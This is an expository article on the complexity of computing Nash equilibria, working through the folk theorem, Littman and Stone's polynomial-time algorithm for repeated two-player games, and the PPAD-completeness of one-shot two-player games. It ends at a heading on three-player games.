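# Computing equilibria in one-shot and repeated games, and why a third player makes it harder

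## Games, repetition and the folk theorem

A game, in the mathematical sense, is a situation in which several players each choose an action and everyone's result depends on everyone's choice. Auctions, arms races and chess are all games in this sense. The standard prediction for how a game will go is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It consists of a strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Nash proved in papers of 1950 and 1951 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium. The proof assumes that players may choose their actions at random.

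Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when one is known to exist, and how hard depends on the number of players and whether the game repeats. Researchers believe that no fast general method exists for two players who play only once. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gave a fast method for two players who repeat the same game forever. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that the problem becomes hard again when three players repeat a game forever. The reason has to do with how players punish one another, and explaining it requires a few definitions.

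### A game played once

In a repeated game, players play the same stage game again and again. The stage game has k players, each with a finite set of actions, and a table that lists the payoff uᵢ(a) to each player i for every combination a of actions. All players choose at the same time. A player may also use a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each action, and then cares about the expected payoff. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed actions, because every action loses to another, but it has an equilibrium in which both players choose each action with probability one third.

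Write α for a list of mixed actions, one per player, and α₋ᵢ for the same list without player i's entry. Then α is an ε-equilibrium if, for every player i and every action a′ᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(α) + ε.

In words, no player can gain more than ε if only they change their action. Setting ε = 0 gives a Nash equilibrium. It is enough to test deviations to unmixed actions, because a mixed action earns a weighted average of what its component actions earn, which cannot exceed the largest of those payoffs.

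The most familiar stage game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The online textbook chapter *Repeated Games* presents it as two construction firms bidding for city contracts. Each firm can cooperate with its rival by bidding high or defect by bidding low. If both bid high, each earns a good margin, worth 3. If only one bids low, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both bid low, the price war leaves each with 1. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

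| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A firm that cooperates with any positive probability would therefore gain by always defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed actions are available. Both firms would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but it is only a 2-equilibrium because each firm could gain 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting.

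One more number describes a player's position in the stage game. Suppose that all the other players gang up on player i, with no aim except to keep i's payoff low, and that i responds to their mixed actions as well as possible. The lowest payoff to which they can hold i is i's minmax value:

θᵢ = min over α₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ].

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival who defects holds the other firm to 1, while a rival who cooperates lets it earn 5, so the minmax value is 1. The list of all players' minmax values is the threat point, here (1, 1). Randomising can make a punishment harsher. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a punisher who always plays rock lets the opponent win every time, whereas one who randomises evenly holds the opponent to 0. (Definitions vary. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*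 (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020), for example, uses only unmixed actions, which can give a higher value.) When there are two or more punishers, the definition requires them to randomise independently of each other, which makes no difference in a two-player game because there is only one punisher.

### The same game, round after round

In the repeated game, the same players play the stage game in every round, and after each round everyone sees what everyone did. The record of past rounds is the history. A strategy assigns a mixed action to every possible history, including histories that cannot occur if the player follows it, so strategies are very large objects. In a game with two players and two actions each, an unmixed strategy for two rounds consists of one choice at the start and one more for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. Each player therefore has 2⁵ = 32 unmixed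 strategies for two rounds, and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 for three.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down when the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because no one can punish them afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most of the theory therefore concerns games with no known end.

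An infinite stream of payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃, … needs a rule that turns it into a single number, and two rules are in common use. The average payoff is the long-run mean per round:

lim inf, as T grows, of (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T.

The "lim inf" is there for streams whose running mean never settles; it picks out the lowest level to which the mean keeps returning. No finite number of rounds matters under this rule. A player who earns 0 for a million rounds and 3 ever after has an average payoff of exactly 3. The discounted payoff, by contrast, gives each round γ times the weight of the one before, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

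(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ in front rescales the sum so that earning 3 in every round is worth 3. In their lecture slides *Repeated Games*, Leyton-Brown and Wright note that γ can measure either patience or the probability that the game continues for another round, and that the mathematics is the same. Under the second interpretation, the game lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average.

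Now let both construction firms use grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. If both keep to it, each earns 3 per round. A firm that defects gets 5 in that round and afterwards faces permanent defection, against which it can do no better than 1. Counted from the round of the defection, its discounted payoff is

(1 − γ) · 5 + γ · 1 = 5 − 4γ.

Defecting gives no advantage as long as its value is at most 3, that is, when γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is the one-round gain from defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the defection payoff and the punishment payoff. Defecting is worth 4 at γ = 1/4, so cooperation fails, and 2 at γ = 3/4, so cooperation holds. Under the average payoff there is no threshold to compute, because the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3 regardless of the payoff in the round of the defection.

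The threshold can be much higher. *War and Peace*, Aumann's 2005 Nobel lecture, describes a game in which Rowena chooses between an even division, 10 for each player, and a greedy one, 100 for herself and 1 for Colin. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to acquiesce or to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. If they play once, the only equilibrium is for Rowena to choose the greedy division and Colin to acquiesce. If they play repeatedly, Colin can threaten to cancel forever after the first greedy division. Rowena then compares 10 with (1 − γ) · 100, so the threat works only if γ is at least 0.9. Aumann expressed this as a discount rate of at most 10%.

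Colin would reduce his own payoff by 1 in every round if he carried out his threat. The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because he never has to carry it out if everyone keeps to the agreed path. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter concept that requires threats to be credible.

### The folk theorem

Both examples are cases of a general result. A list of payoffs, one per player, is feasible if it is an average over outcomes of the stage game, with fractions of whole numbers as weights. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax value. For average payoffs and any number of players, the folk theorem has two parts:

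1. Every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player at least their minmax value.
2. Every feasible and individually rational list of payoffs is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof is short, and the later search for algorithms refers back to it throughout. Leyton-Brown and Wright give it as follows.

For the first part, suppose some strategies give player i less than θᵢ. After each history, the other players' strategies prescribe mixed actions for the next round, and player i can work these out and play a best response to them in that round. By the definition of the minmax value, this response earns at least θᵢ in expectation in every round, and therefore on average. So player i gains by changing strategy alone, and the original strategies are not an equilibrium.

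The second part builds an equilibrium out of a schedule and a punishment. The weights of the target payoffs have a common denominator m, so each outcome has weight β/m for some whole number β. The players repeat a cycle of m rounds in which each outcome occurs β times, so their average payoffs equal the target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Column might always cooperate while Row alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row then averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and Column (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Both averages exceed 1, so the theorem covers this lopsided arrangement as well as steady cooperation.

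For the punishment, the strategies add a rule: if player j departs from the schedule, all the others switch forever to the mixed actions that hold j to θⱼ. The schedule contains only unmixed actions, so everyone sees a departure as soon as it happens. From then on j earns at most θⱼ per round, which is no more than the schedule offered, and whatever j gained in the round of the departure disappears from the long-run average. Nobody gains by leaving the schedule alone, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. (If two players leave it in the same round, the strategies can prescribe anything at all, because a Nash equilibrium has to withstand only one departure at a time.)

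With discounting, the one-round gain from defecting matters again. The usual version of the theorem therefore requires payoffs strictly above the minmax values and a γ close enough to 1. The required γ depends on the schedule. Under the lopsided schedule, Column is most tempted to defect in the rounds of mutual cooperation. In those rounds, staying with the schedule is worth 3/(1 + γ) and defecting is worth 5 − 4γ, so Column stays only if γ is at least about 0.84, compared with 1/2 under steady cooperation.

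Row could go further and exploit Column in two rounds out of three. Row then averages 13/3 and Column exactly 1, which is still an equilibrium under average payoffs. With discounting, it is not an equilibrium for any γ below 1, because at the start of the two rounds in which Row exploits it, Column does better by defecting immediately and getting 1 in every round from then on.

The folk theorem is so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in words, writing that many agreements hold only through "the recognition of future opportunities for agreement" that cheating would destroy (quoted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences). James Friedman published a version for discounted payoffs in 1971, in which players punish by reverting to an equilibrium of the stage game. That threat is credible,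 but it supports only payoffs above those of the stage-game equilibrium. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1976 that, with average payoffs, credible threats can sustain every payoff that the original theorem allows. Ariel Rubinstein independently proved a similar result, and by Aumann's account both papers appeared in print only in 1994. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin gave the general formulation for discounted payoffs, using minmax punishments instead of Friedman's milder ones.

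### Computing a strategy that never ends

An equilibrium of the stage game is a short list of probabilities that an algorithm can print. A strategy for the infinitely repeated game is a table with infinitely many rows, so algorithms for repeated games output a program for each player instead. Borgs and colleagues formalize these programs as strategy machines. The algorithm takes the payoff table of the stage game as input and outputs one machine per player. Each machine reads the history so far and returns the probabilities for that player's next action within a stated running time. The output is correct if the strategies that the machines carry out form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game.

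Most strategies in a repeated game cannot be implemented by any computer program, as Ben-Porath (1991) remarked in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. There are uncountably many strategies but only countably many programs. The folk theorem needs only strategies that a finite automaton can play. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the other players' latest actions. Grim trigger needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect forever", and switches permanently from the first to the second if the rival defects once. The general construction needs one state for each round of the cycle and one punishment state for each opponent, provided that a state may prescribe a mixed action.

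Even when strategies are programs, a player who maximizes the average payoff may have no best response. Dargaj and Simonsen describe an opponent who withholds a reward until the player first makes a certain move. If that happens in round t, the opponent from then on grants the reward in all but one of every t + 1 rounds. Waiting one more round always raises the rate of reward, and the delay doesn't lower the long-run average, so this simple program has no best response. They also construct programs that have a best response, but none that a program can play. Such programs exist in every two-player game where a player can earn more than the unmixed minmax value, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. An algorithm that outputs programs therefore has to choose ones that can be proved to form an equilibrium, and the folk theorem supplies that proof for its schedule and punishment.

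Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. Here the input is the payoff table, which contains k · nᵏ numbers for k players with n actions each. The distinction is crude, but it separates very different rates of growth. At n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

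Nobody knows how to prove that most hard-looking problems lack a polynomial-time algorithm, so theorists look for evidence by comparing problems with each other. One such problem is to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. A computer can check a proposed colouring quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every network that has one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including colouring. Borgs and colleagues cite a 1989 result that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game, played once, has an equilibrium in which neither player's payoff is negative. An equilibrium of some kind always exists, so theorists use a different class, PPAD, to measure the difficulty of finding any equilibrium at all.

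### Why repetition looked like a way out

If the players play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, regardless of history, they are also in equilibrium in the repeated game. Finding an equilibrium this way is as hard as solving the one-shot problem. The folk theorem seemed to offer many other equilibria. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium payoff, (1, 1), but in the repeated game with average payoffs, every feasible point in the four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (1, 13/3), (3, 3) and (13/3, 1) is an equilibrium payoff.

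Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, describe the hope that an equilibrium would be easier to find because the folk theorem gives repeated games so many of them. Borgs and colleagues go further and call it a common belief in game theory that equilibria of repeated games are easy to play. There was a good argument for this belief, because the theorem's proof is close to an algorithm and doesn't require finding an equilibrium of the stage game. The players only have to compute a schedule that gives everyone enough, the threat point, and the mixed actions that enforce the threat point.

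## An algorithm for two players, 2003 to 2005

Littman and Stone turned the folk theorem's proof into a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium of an infinitely repeated two-player game, where payoffs are averaged over the rounds. They presented a first version at a conference on electronic commerce in 2003 and published the full paper in 2005. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed for a single round was then a well-known open problem, although the repeated game looks like the larger task.

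Vincent Conitzer's lecture slides on repeated games reduce the method to its essentials:

1. Compute each player's minmax value and the mixed action with which the opponent enforces it.
2. Find a feasible point that gives both players at least their minmax values.
3. Combine a rotation through outcomes that average to that point with the punishments, as in the folk theorem's proof.

### Threats without conversation

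The idea dates from 2001, when Littman and Stone worked at AT&T Labs and studied the auctions in which the US government sells radio spectrum. Bidders in these auctions may not negotiate with each other, but they can threaten each other through their bids. Stone and Littman gave an example in a talk, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and is competing with bidder B for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million on licence 37 and $13,000,037 on licence 63. The last two digits of the second bid point A to the first, and A can infer that competing for licence 63 will make licence 37 more expensive.

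*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) describes a program called Godfather that makes such threats in any repeated two-player game. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, and plays its half. Whenever the opponent fails to play the other half, Godfather holds the opponent to the minmax value in the next round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

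They tested Godfather against Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the two construction firms. After 25,000 rounds of practice, two Q-learners earned only about 1.2 per round against each other, close to the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. Godfather earned 2.95 against a learner that remembered its own previous action, but only 1.38 on average against one with no memory, which could not connect a punishment with the move that had caused it.

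These pairings need not be equilibria, since a cleverer opponent might exploit a Q-learner. But in a 2001 research note, Littman and Stone had already given a polynomial-time method for computing pairs of threatening strategies that are equilibria. That note has almost the same title as the later paper.

### Computing the punishments

In one example game, each player chooses heads (H), tails (T) or cooperate (C). If neither cooperates, Row gets 1 when the choices match and Column gets 1 when they differ. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 3.

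| | Column H | Column T | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row H** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row T** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Row C** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Nobody cooperates if the game is played once. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability r. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2r, while tossing a fair coin between H and T has one of 0.5 + 2.5r, which is always more. That leaves only H and T, and the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5.

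To find the harshest punishment for Row, forget Column's own payoffs and suppose that Column only wants Row's payoff to be low. This turns the game into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let Column play H, T and C with probabilities y_H, y_T and y_C, and let z be a ceiling on what Row can earn. Column's task is then to

minimize z, subject to

- y_H + 3y_C ≤ z (what Row earns from H),
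- y_T + 3y_C ≤ z (what Row earns from T),
- 2y_C ≤ z (what Row earns from C),
- y_H + y_T + y_C = 1, with no probability below zero.

Adding the first two lines gives 1 + 5y_C ≤ 2z, so z is at least 0.5. It equals 0.5 only if Column never cooperates and plays H and T equally often. The same calculation with the roles swapped gives 0.5 for Column, so the threat point is (0.5, 0.5). A punisher who could not randomize could only hold the other player down to 1, because Row would match a predictable H or T, and Column would avoid matching it.

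This problem is a linear program because it minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. If each player has n actions, the program has n + 1 unknowns and one ceiling constraint for each of the victim's actions. The constraints are linear because there is only one punisher, so each term is a known payoff times one unknown probability. If two punishers randomized independently, the constraints would contain products of unknown probabilities, and the method would fail.

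Row can also use the same zero-sum game to find the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever Column does. The fair coin guarantees 0.5 here, since it earns 0.5 against H, 0.5 against T and 3 against C. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the lowest payoff to which a punisher can hold a player always equals the highest payoff that the player can guarantee. So each of the two zero-sum games gives the algorithm a punishing strategy for one player and a defensive strategy for the other.

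Step 2 cannot fail. If both players use their defensive strategies, each gets at least the minmax value, so at least one feasible point meets the requirement. Conitzer suggests in his slides using this point. It is enough for an equilibrium under average payoffs, but the equilibrium may be a poor one. In the example it gives each player 0.5, when 2 is available.

### From a point to a cycle

The algorithm looks for feasible payoffs that give both players strictly more than the threat point. Each outcome of the stage game is a point whose coordinates are Row's and Column's payoffs, and the feasible payoffs fill the smallest convex polygon containing these points. If some point in the polygon gives both players more than the threat point, increasing both payoffs from there leads to a point on an edge. Every point on an edge is a weighted average of the two outcomes at its ends, so the algorithm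 never needs to mix more than two outcomes.

Stone and Littman sum this up in their talk as the "Extended Godfather Theorem". Every repeated two-player game has at least one of the following: a one-shot equilibrium that gives both players at least their minmax values, a single outcome that threats can hold in place, or a pair of outcomes that the players can visit in a fixed sequence, also held in place by threats. To illustrate the last case, suppose the threat point is (1, 1) and the best outcomes pay (4, 0) and (0, 4). Neither outcome alone is acceptable to both players, but alternating between them gives each player an average of 2.

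A computer can test each outcome on its own and then every pair. With 100 actions per player, there are 10,000 outcomes and about 50 million pairs. The number of pairs grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but tracing the edge of the polygon is much quicker than testing them all. The two linear programs are then the most demanding part of the algorithm, as Andersen and Conitzer (2013) note in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*.

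The cycle requires the weights on the two outcomes to be fractions of whole numbers. They are if the payoff table contains only such fractions, because linear equations with fractions as coefficients have fractions as solutions.

In the heads-and-tails game the search ends at once, because mutual cooperation pays (2, 2). Both players cooperate in every round, and if one stops, the other tosses the coin between H and T forever. A player who defects gets 3 once and at most 0.5 per round afterwards, so the long-run average falls from 2 to 0.5 at best. With discounting, defecting is worth

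(1 − γ) · 3 + γ · 0.5 = 3 − 2.5γ,

which is no more than 2 if γ is at least 0.4. If the players could only punish with unmixed actions, they would need γ of at least 0.5.

With average payoffs, punishment does not have to last forever. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, explain the construction with punishments that last just long enough to cancel the largest possible gain from deviating, after which the players return to the cycle. One round is enough in the heads-and-tails game, because the defector gains 1 by defecting and loses at least 1.5 in the round of punishment. The punisher's losses are also temporary, so carrying out the threat does not lower the punisher's long-run average payoff. For this reason Burkov and Chaib-draa, like Conitzer, credit Littman and Stone with computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium and not just a Nash equilibrium.

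### When there is nothing to gain

In some games no feasible point gives both players more than the threat point. Rock-paper-scissors is one, since any payoff above 0 for one player means a payoff below 0 for the other. With no better point for threats to enforce, the algorithm can return a one-shot equilibrium for the players to repeat. The algorithm was meant to avoid computing one-shot equilibria, but computing one is easy in these games.

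When both players use their defensive strategies, at most one can gain by switching. Suppose both could. If Row switched, Row would get more than its minmax value, and Column would still get at least its own, because Column's defensive strategy guarantees it. If Column switched, the same would hold with the roles reversed. The average of these two results would give both players more than their minmax values, and there is no such point. If one player can gain, that player switches to a best response. If the other could then gain by switching, a suitable average of the results before and after the second switch would again give both players more than their minmax values. So neither can gain, and the pair is an equilibrium.

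Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the method to games in which the situation changes from move to move. Their algorithm returns the two defensive strategies in this case and leaves out the possible switch. This works for zero-sum games, but in other games ties can leave a player with a reason to switch. Suppose Column always gets 0, and Row gets 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise. Row can guarantee only 0, so playing A is as good a defence as playing B. But if Column happens to play B, Row should switch from A to B.

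Therefore, if one-shot equilibria are hard to find in a two-player game, both players must be able to gain from cooperating. The algorithm doesn't need a one-shot equilibrium in these games, because threats can sustain the cooperation.

### Long cycles in short programs

A cycle can be exponentially long, so a polynomial-time algorithm can't always print it. Suppose that Column can accept or walk away, and that Row can choose a large transfer, a small favour, or walking away. If either walks away, both get 0. If Column accepts, the large transfer gives Row 1,000,000 and Column −1,000,000, while the small favour gives Row −1 and Column 2. The threat point is (0, 0), because a player who walks away holds the other to 0 and guarantees 0 for themselves.

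For both players to gain, Row must do between 500,000 and 1,000,000 small favours for every large transfer. With 750,000 favours, Row gains 250,000 per cycle and Column gains 500,000. A finite automaton with a separate state for every round would need 750,001 states to describe this cycle, although no number in the payoff table has more than seven digits. Adding three zeros to the large payoffs would make the cycle a thousand times longer.

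Littman and Stone solve this by giving the automaton a counter, which keeps the strategy both finite-state and short to write down. A short program can then play the transfer once, play the favour 750,000 times, and start again, punishing the other player for any departure from this sequence. The number 750,000 takes 20 binary digits to store, and a number a thousand times larger takes only 10 more. The description of the machine therefore grows with the number of digits in the payoffs, not with their size. A counter can also keep track of a long punishment.

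The example also shows how much the result depends on average payoffs. With discounting, Row would accept 750,000 small losses for one distant transfer only if γ were above 0.999999.

### Which point to aim at

Usually many points lie above the threat point, and the folk theorem doesn't determine which one to choose. Munoz de Cote and Littman define each player's advantage as the payoff minus the minmax value, and discuss two ways to choose. The egalitarian point maximizes the smaller advantage. The Nash bargaining solution, which Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the two advantages. A third candidate is the point with the highest total payoff among those that give both players at least their minmax values.

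For a two-player payoff table, all three take little extra computation once the threat point is known. Another linear program finds the egalitarian point by choosing weights on the outcomes to maximize a number t, on condition that each player gets at least their minmax value plus t. The highest total can also be found with a linear program. The Nash product isn't linear, but along any edge of the polygon it is a quadratic function of the weight on one endpoint, so the computer can use a formula to find the peak on each edge and then compare the peaks. A linear program can also decide whether the repeated game with average payoffs has an equilibrium in which neither player's payoff is negative, a question that is NP-hard for a single round.

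In the heads-and-tails game, all three criteria select mutual cooperation, but in other games they can disagree sharply. In one of Munoz de Cote and Littman's test games, players A and B move on a grid. Reaching a goal adds 100 to a player's payoff, and each step subtracts 10. A player who gets no cooperation earns 0. If B hangs back by one square, both reach a goal at the same time, and A gets 32.13 and B gets 42.13. If B steps aside completely, A gets 85 and B loses 10. Mixing these two ways of playing in different proportions gives the following results.

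| Aim | Share of rounds in which B steps aside | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 9.5% | 37.2 | 37.2 | 74.3 |
| Nash bargaining | 10.0% | 37.4 | 36.9 | 74.3 |
| Highest total | 80.8% | 74.9 | 0 | 74.9 |

The highest total is less than 1% above the other two, and to reach it B has to give up everything it could gain from cooperating. This is still an equilibrium under average payoffs, because B does no worse than it would under punishment.

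The choice of target point matters even when the candidates are close together, because the algorithm computes a strategy for each player and the two strategies form an equilibrium only as a pair. If A runs a program that targets the egalitarian point and B runs one that targets the Nash bargaining solution, their schedules will eventually prescribe different moves for the same round, even though the two points differ by less than 0.3 for either player. Each program will then treat the mismatch as a deviation and start to punish.

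## Why the one-shot game is hard, 1989 to today

The first hardness results for one-shot games were about equilibria with some desirable property, such as a high total payoff. According to *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017), Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel were the first to study yes-or-no questions about games, and in 1989 they showed that several are NP-hard even for two players. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proved a family of these results with one construction that needs only two players in symmetric roles.

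Their construction starts from the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables makes every clause true. In the corresponding game, each player names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause, or plays a safe action f. The payoffs are as follows.

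- If both play f, each gets 0. If only one plays f, that player gets 1 and the other −2.
- If both name literals, each gets 1, unless the literals contradict each other. In that case each gets −2.
- If one names a literal and the other a variable or clause, the first gets −2. The second gets 2 − n if the literal belongs to that variable or clause, and 2 if it doesn't.
- In all remaining cases, both get −2.

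Both players choosing f is always an equilibrium, and it gives each of them 0. In any other equilibrium, both players name only literals and each gets 1. Otherwise their payoffs would add up to less than 2, and at least one of them would do better with f. Suppose the opponent names the two literals of some variable with total probability p. Naming that variable gives a player 2 − np, which is more than 1 unless p is at least 1/n, so all n variables must come up equally often. Naming opposite literals lowers the players' payoffs, so both must settle on the same literal for each variable, which gives an assignment. This assignment must make every clause true, because otherwise a player could get 2 by naming a false clause.

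The second kind of equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above 0, or more than one equilibrium, could quickly solve satisfiability. Counting equilibria is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

Some restrictions on the equilibrium do not make it hard to decide whether one exists. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a game has an equilibrium on a given line through the space of mixed actions. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time for planes and other flat spaces of any fixed dimension, but it becomes NP-hard if the dimension grows with the game.

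### Following a path to another end

None of this shows that it is hard to find an equilibrium when any one will do. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, one equilibrium is obvious. Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that asking whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is useless as a test of difficulty, since the answer is always yes.

There is another reason why finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose a quick method could turn any formula into a game so that every equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. If the formula was unsatisfiable, an equilibrium would then be a short, easily checked proof that it has no satisfying assignment. This would imply NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium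 in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, note that NP = coNP would follow if any problem in PPAD were NP-hard.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, in 1994. Its defining problem is End-of-a-Line, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states in terms of two circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor". Each circuit takes a string of m bits and returns another. Together they define a network with one node for every m-bit string and an arrow from x to y whenever S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of paths, loops and isolated nodes. The all-zeros string has an arrow out but none in, so it is the end of a path, and the task is to find another end.

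With three bits, for example, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 011, 110 → 010, and a loop through 001, 111 and 100. Then 011, 110 and 010 are all correct answers. There is always at least one, because the path from the all-zeros string can't revisit a node and must eventually run out of new ones.

Following the path can take too long when m is large. With m = 300, two short circuits can describe a network with more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the path may visit most of them. A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time translation turns it into End-of-a-Line. It is PPAD-complete if a polynomial-time translation also turns End-of-a-Line into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and cryptographers have shown that none exists if certain noisy systems of linear equations, on which some modern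 encryption depends, are as hard to solve as they appear to be.

An algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 shows how two-player equilibria fit this picture. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The Lemke–Howson algorithm drops this condition for one chosen action. Barring ties, the pairs of mixed actions that meet all the other conditions form paths and loops. The ends of the paths are the equilibria of the game, plus one artificial starting point at which neither player plays anything. The algorithm follows the path from that starting point to its other end, which is an equilibrium. In the worst case, this takes exponentially many steps. Aviad Rubinstein explains in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that this structure places the two-player problem in PPAD.

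### Encoding paths in games

Proving that the problem is PPAD-complete required the opposite translation, turning any network of paths into a game whose equilibria reveal an end of a path. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou did this for four-player games in 2005, with a proof in three stages.

The first stage represents the network's paths as thin tubes that wind through a cube without touching. A continuous function maps each point of the cube to a nearby point, moving it along the tube if it lies inside one and in a standard direction if it doesn't. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one point must stay where it is. The construction ensures that such points lie only near an unknown end of a tube.

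The second stage builds a game that computes this function. The game has a large number of players with two actions each, "yes" and "no", and a player's probability of playing "yes" stands for a number. Small groups of players do the arithmetic. Suppose X plays "yes" with probability x, and Z is supposed to play "yes" with probability z = x/2. A mediator W can enforce this with the following payoffs:

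- W earns half a point for "no" if X plays "yes", and one point for "yes" if Z plays "yes".
- Z earns one point for choosing differently from W.

If z were greater than x/2, W would always play "yes", Z would respond with "no", and z would be 0. If z were less than x/2, W would always play "no", Z would respond with "yes", and z would be 1. Both are contradictions, so z equals x/2 in every equilibrium. Similar groups of players add, multiply and compare numbers. The comparing player may do anything when the two numbers are equal, and the proof handles this by averaging over many neighbouring points. The output of the whole computation feeds back in as its input, so an equilibrium of the game encodes a fixed point of the function.

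In the last stage, a few real players act as agents for this crowd. Each agent's action is to name one of its clients and an action for that client. A high-stakes side game, similar to the coin-matching game in the previous section, makes each agent name all its clients about equally often. An agent can name only one client at a time, so clients whose actions jointly affect someone else's payoff need different agents. The first proof needed four agents.

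*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, describes how later proofs reduced the number of players. Chen and Deng reduced it to three, as did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou independently, but neither proof worked for two. In 2006, Chen and Deng proved the two-player case by avoiding multiplication. To enforce z = xy, a mediator's payoff has to depend jointly on X and Y. Without products, each mediator's payoff is a sum of separate effects, so one agent can represent all the mediators and the other all the players who stand for numbers. Finding an exact equilibrium of a one-shot two-player game is therefore PPAD-complete.

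Chen, Deng and Teng then showed that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, finding an ε-equilibrium remains PPAD-complete when ε shrinks as an inverse power of the number of actions n. No algorithm can therefore run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. In 2007 Chen, Teng and Paul Valiant proved the same hardness for win-lose games, where every payoff is 0 or 1, so the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned payoffs. In 2021 Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas proved that exact equilibria are PPAD-complete to find even in symmetric win-lose games, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

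### Three players and irrational numbers

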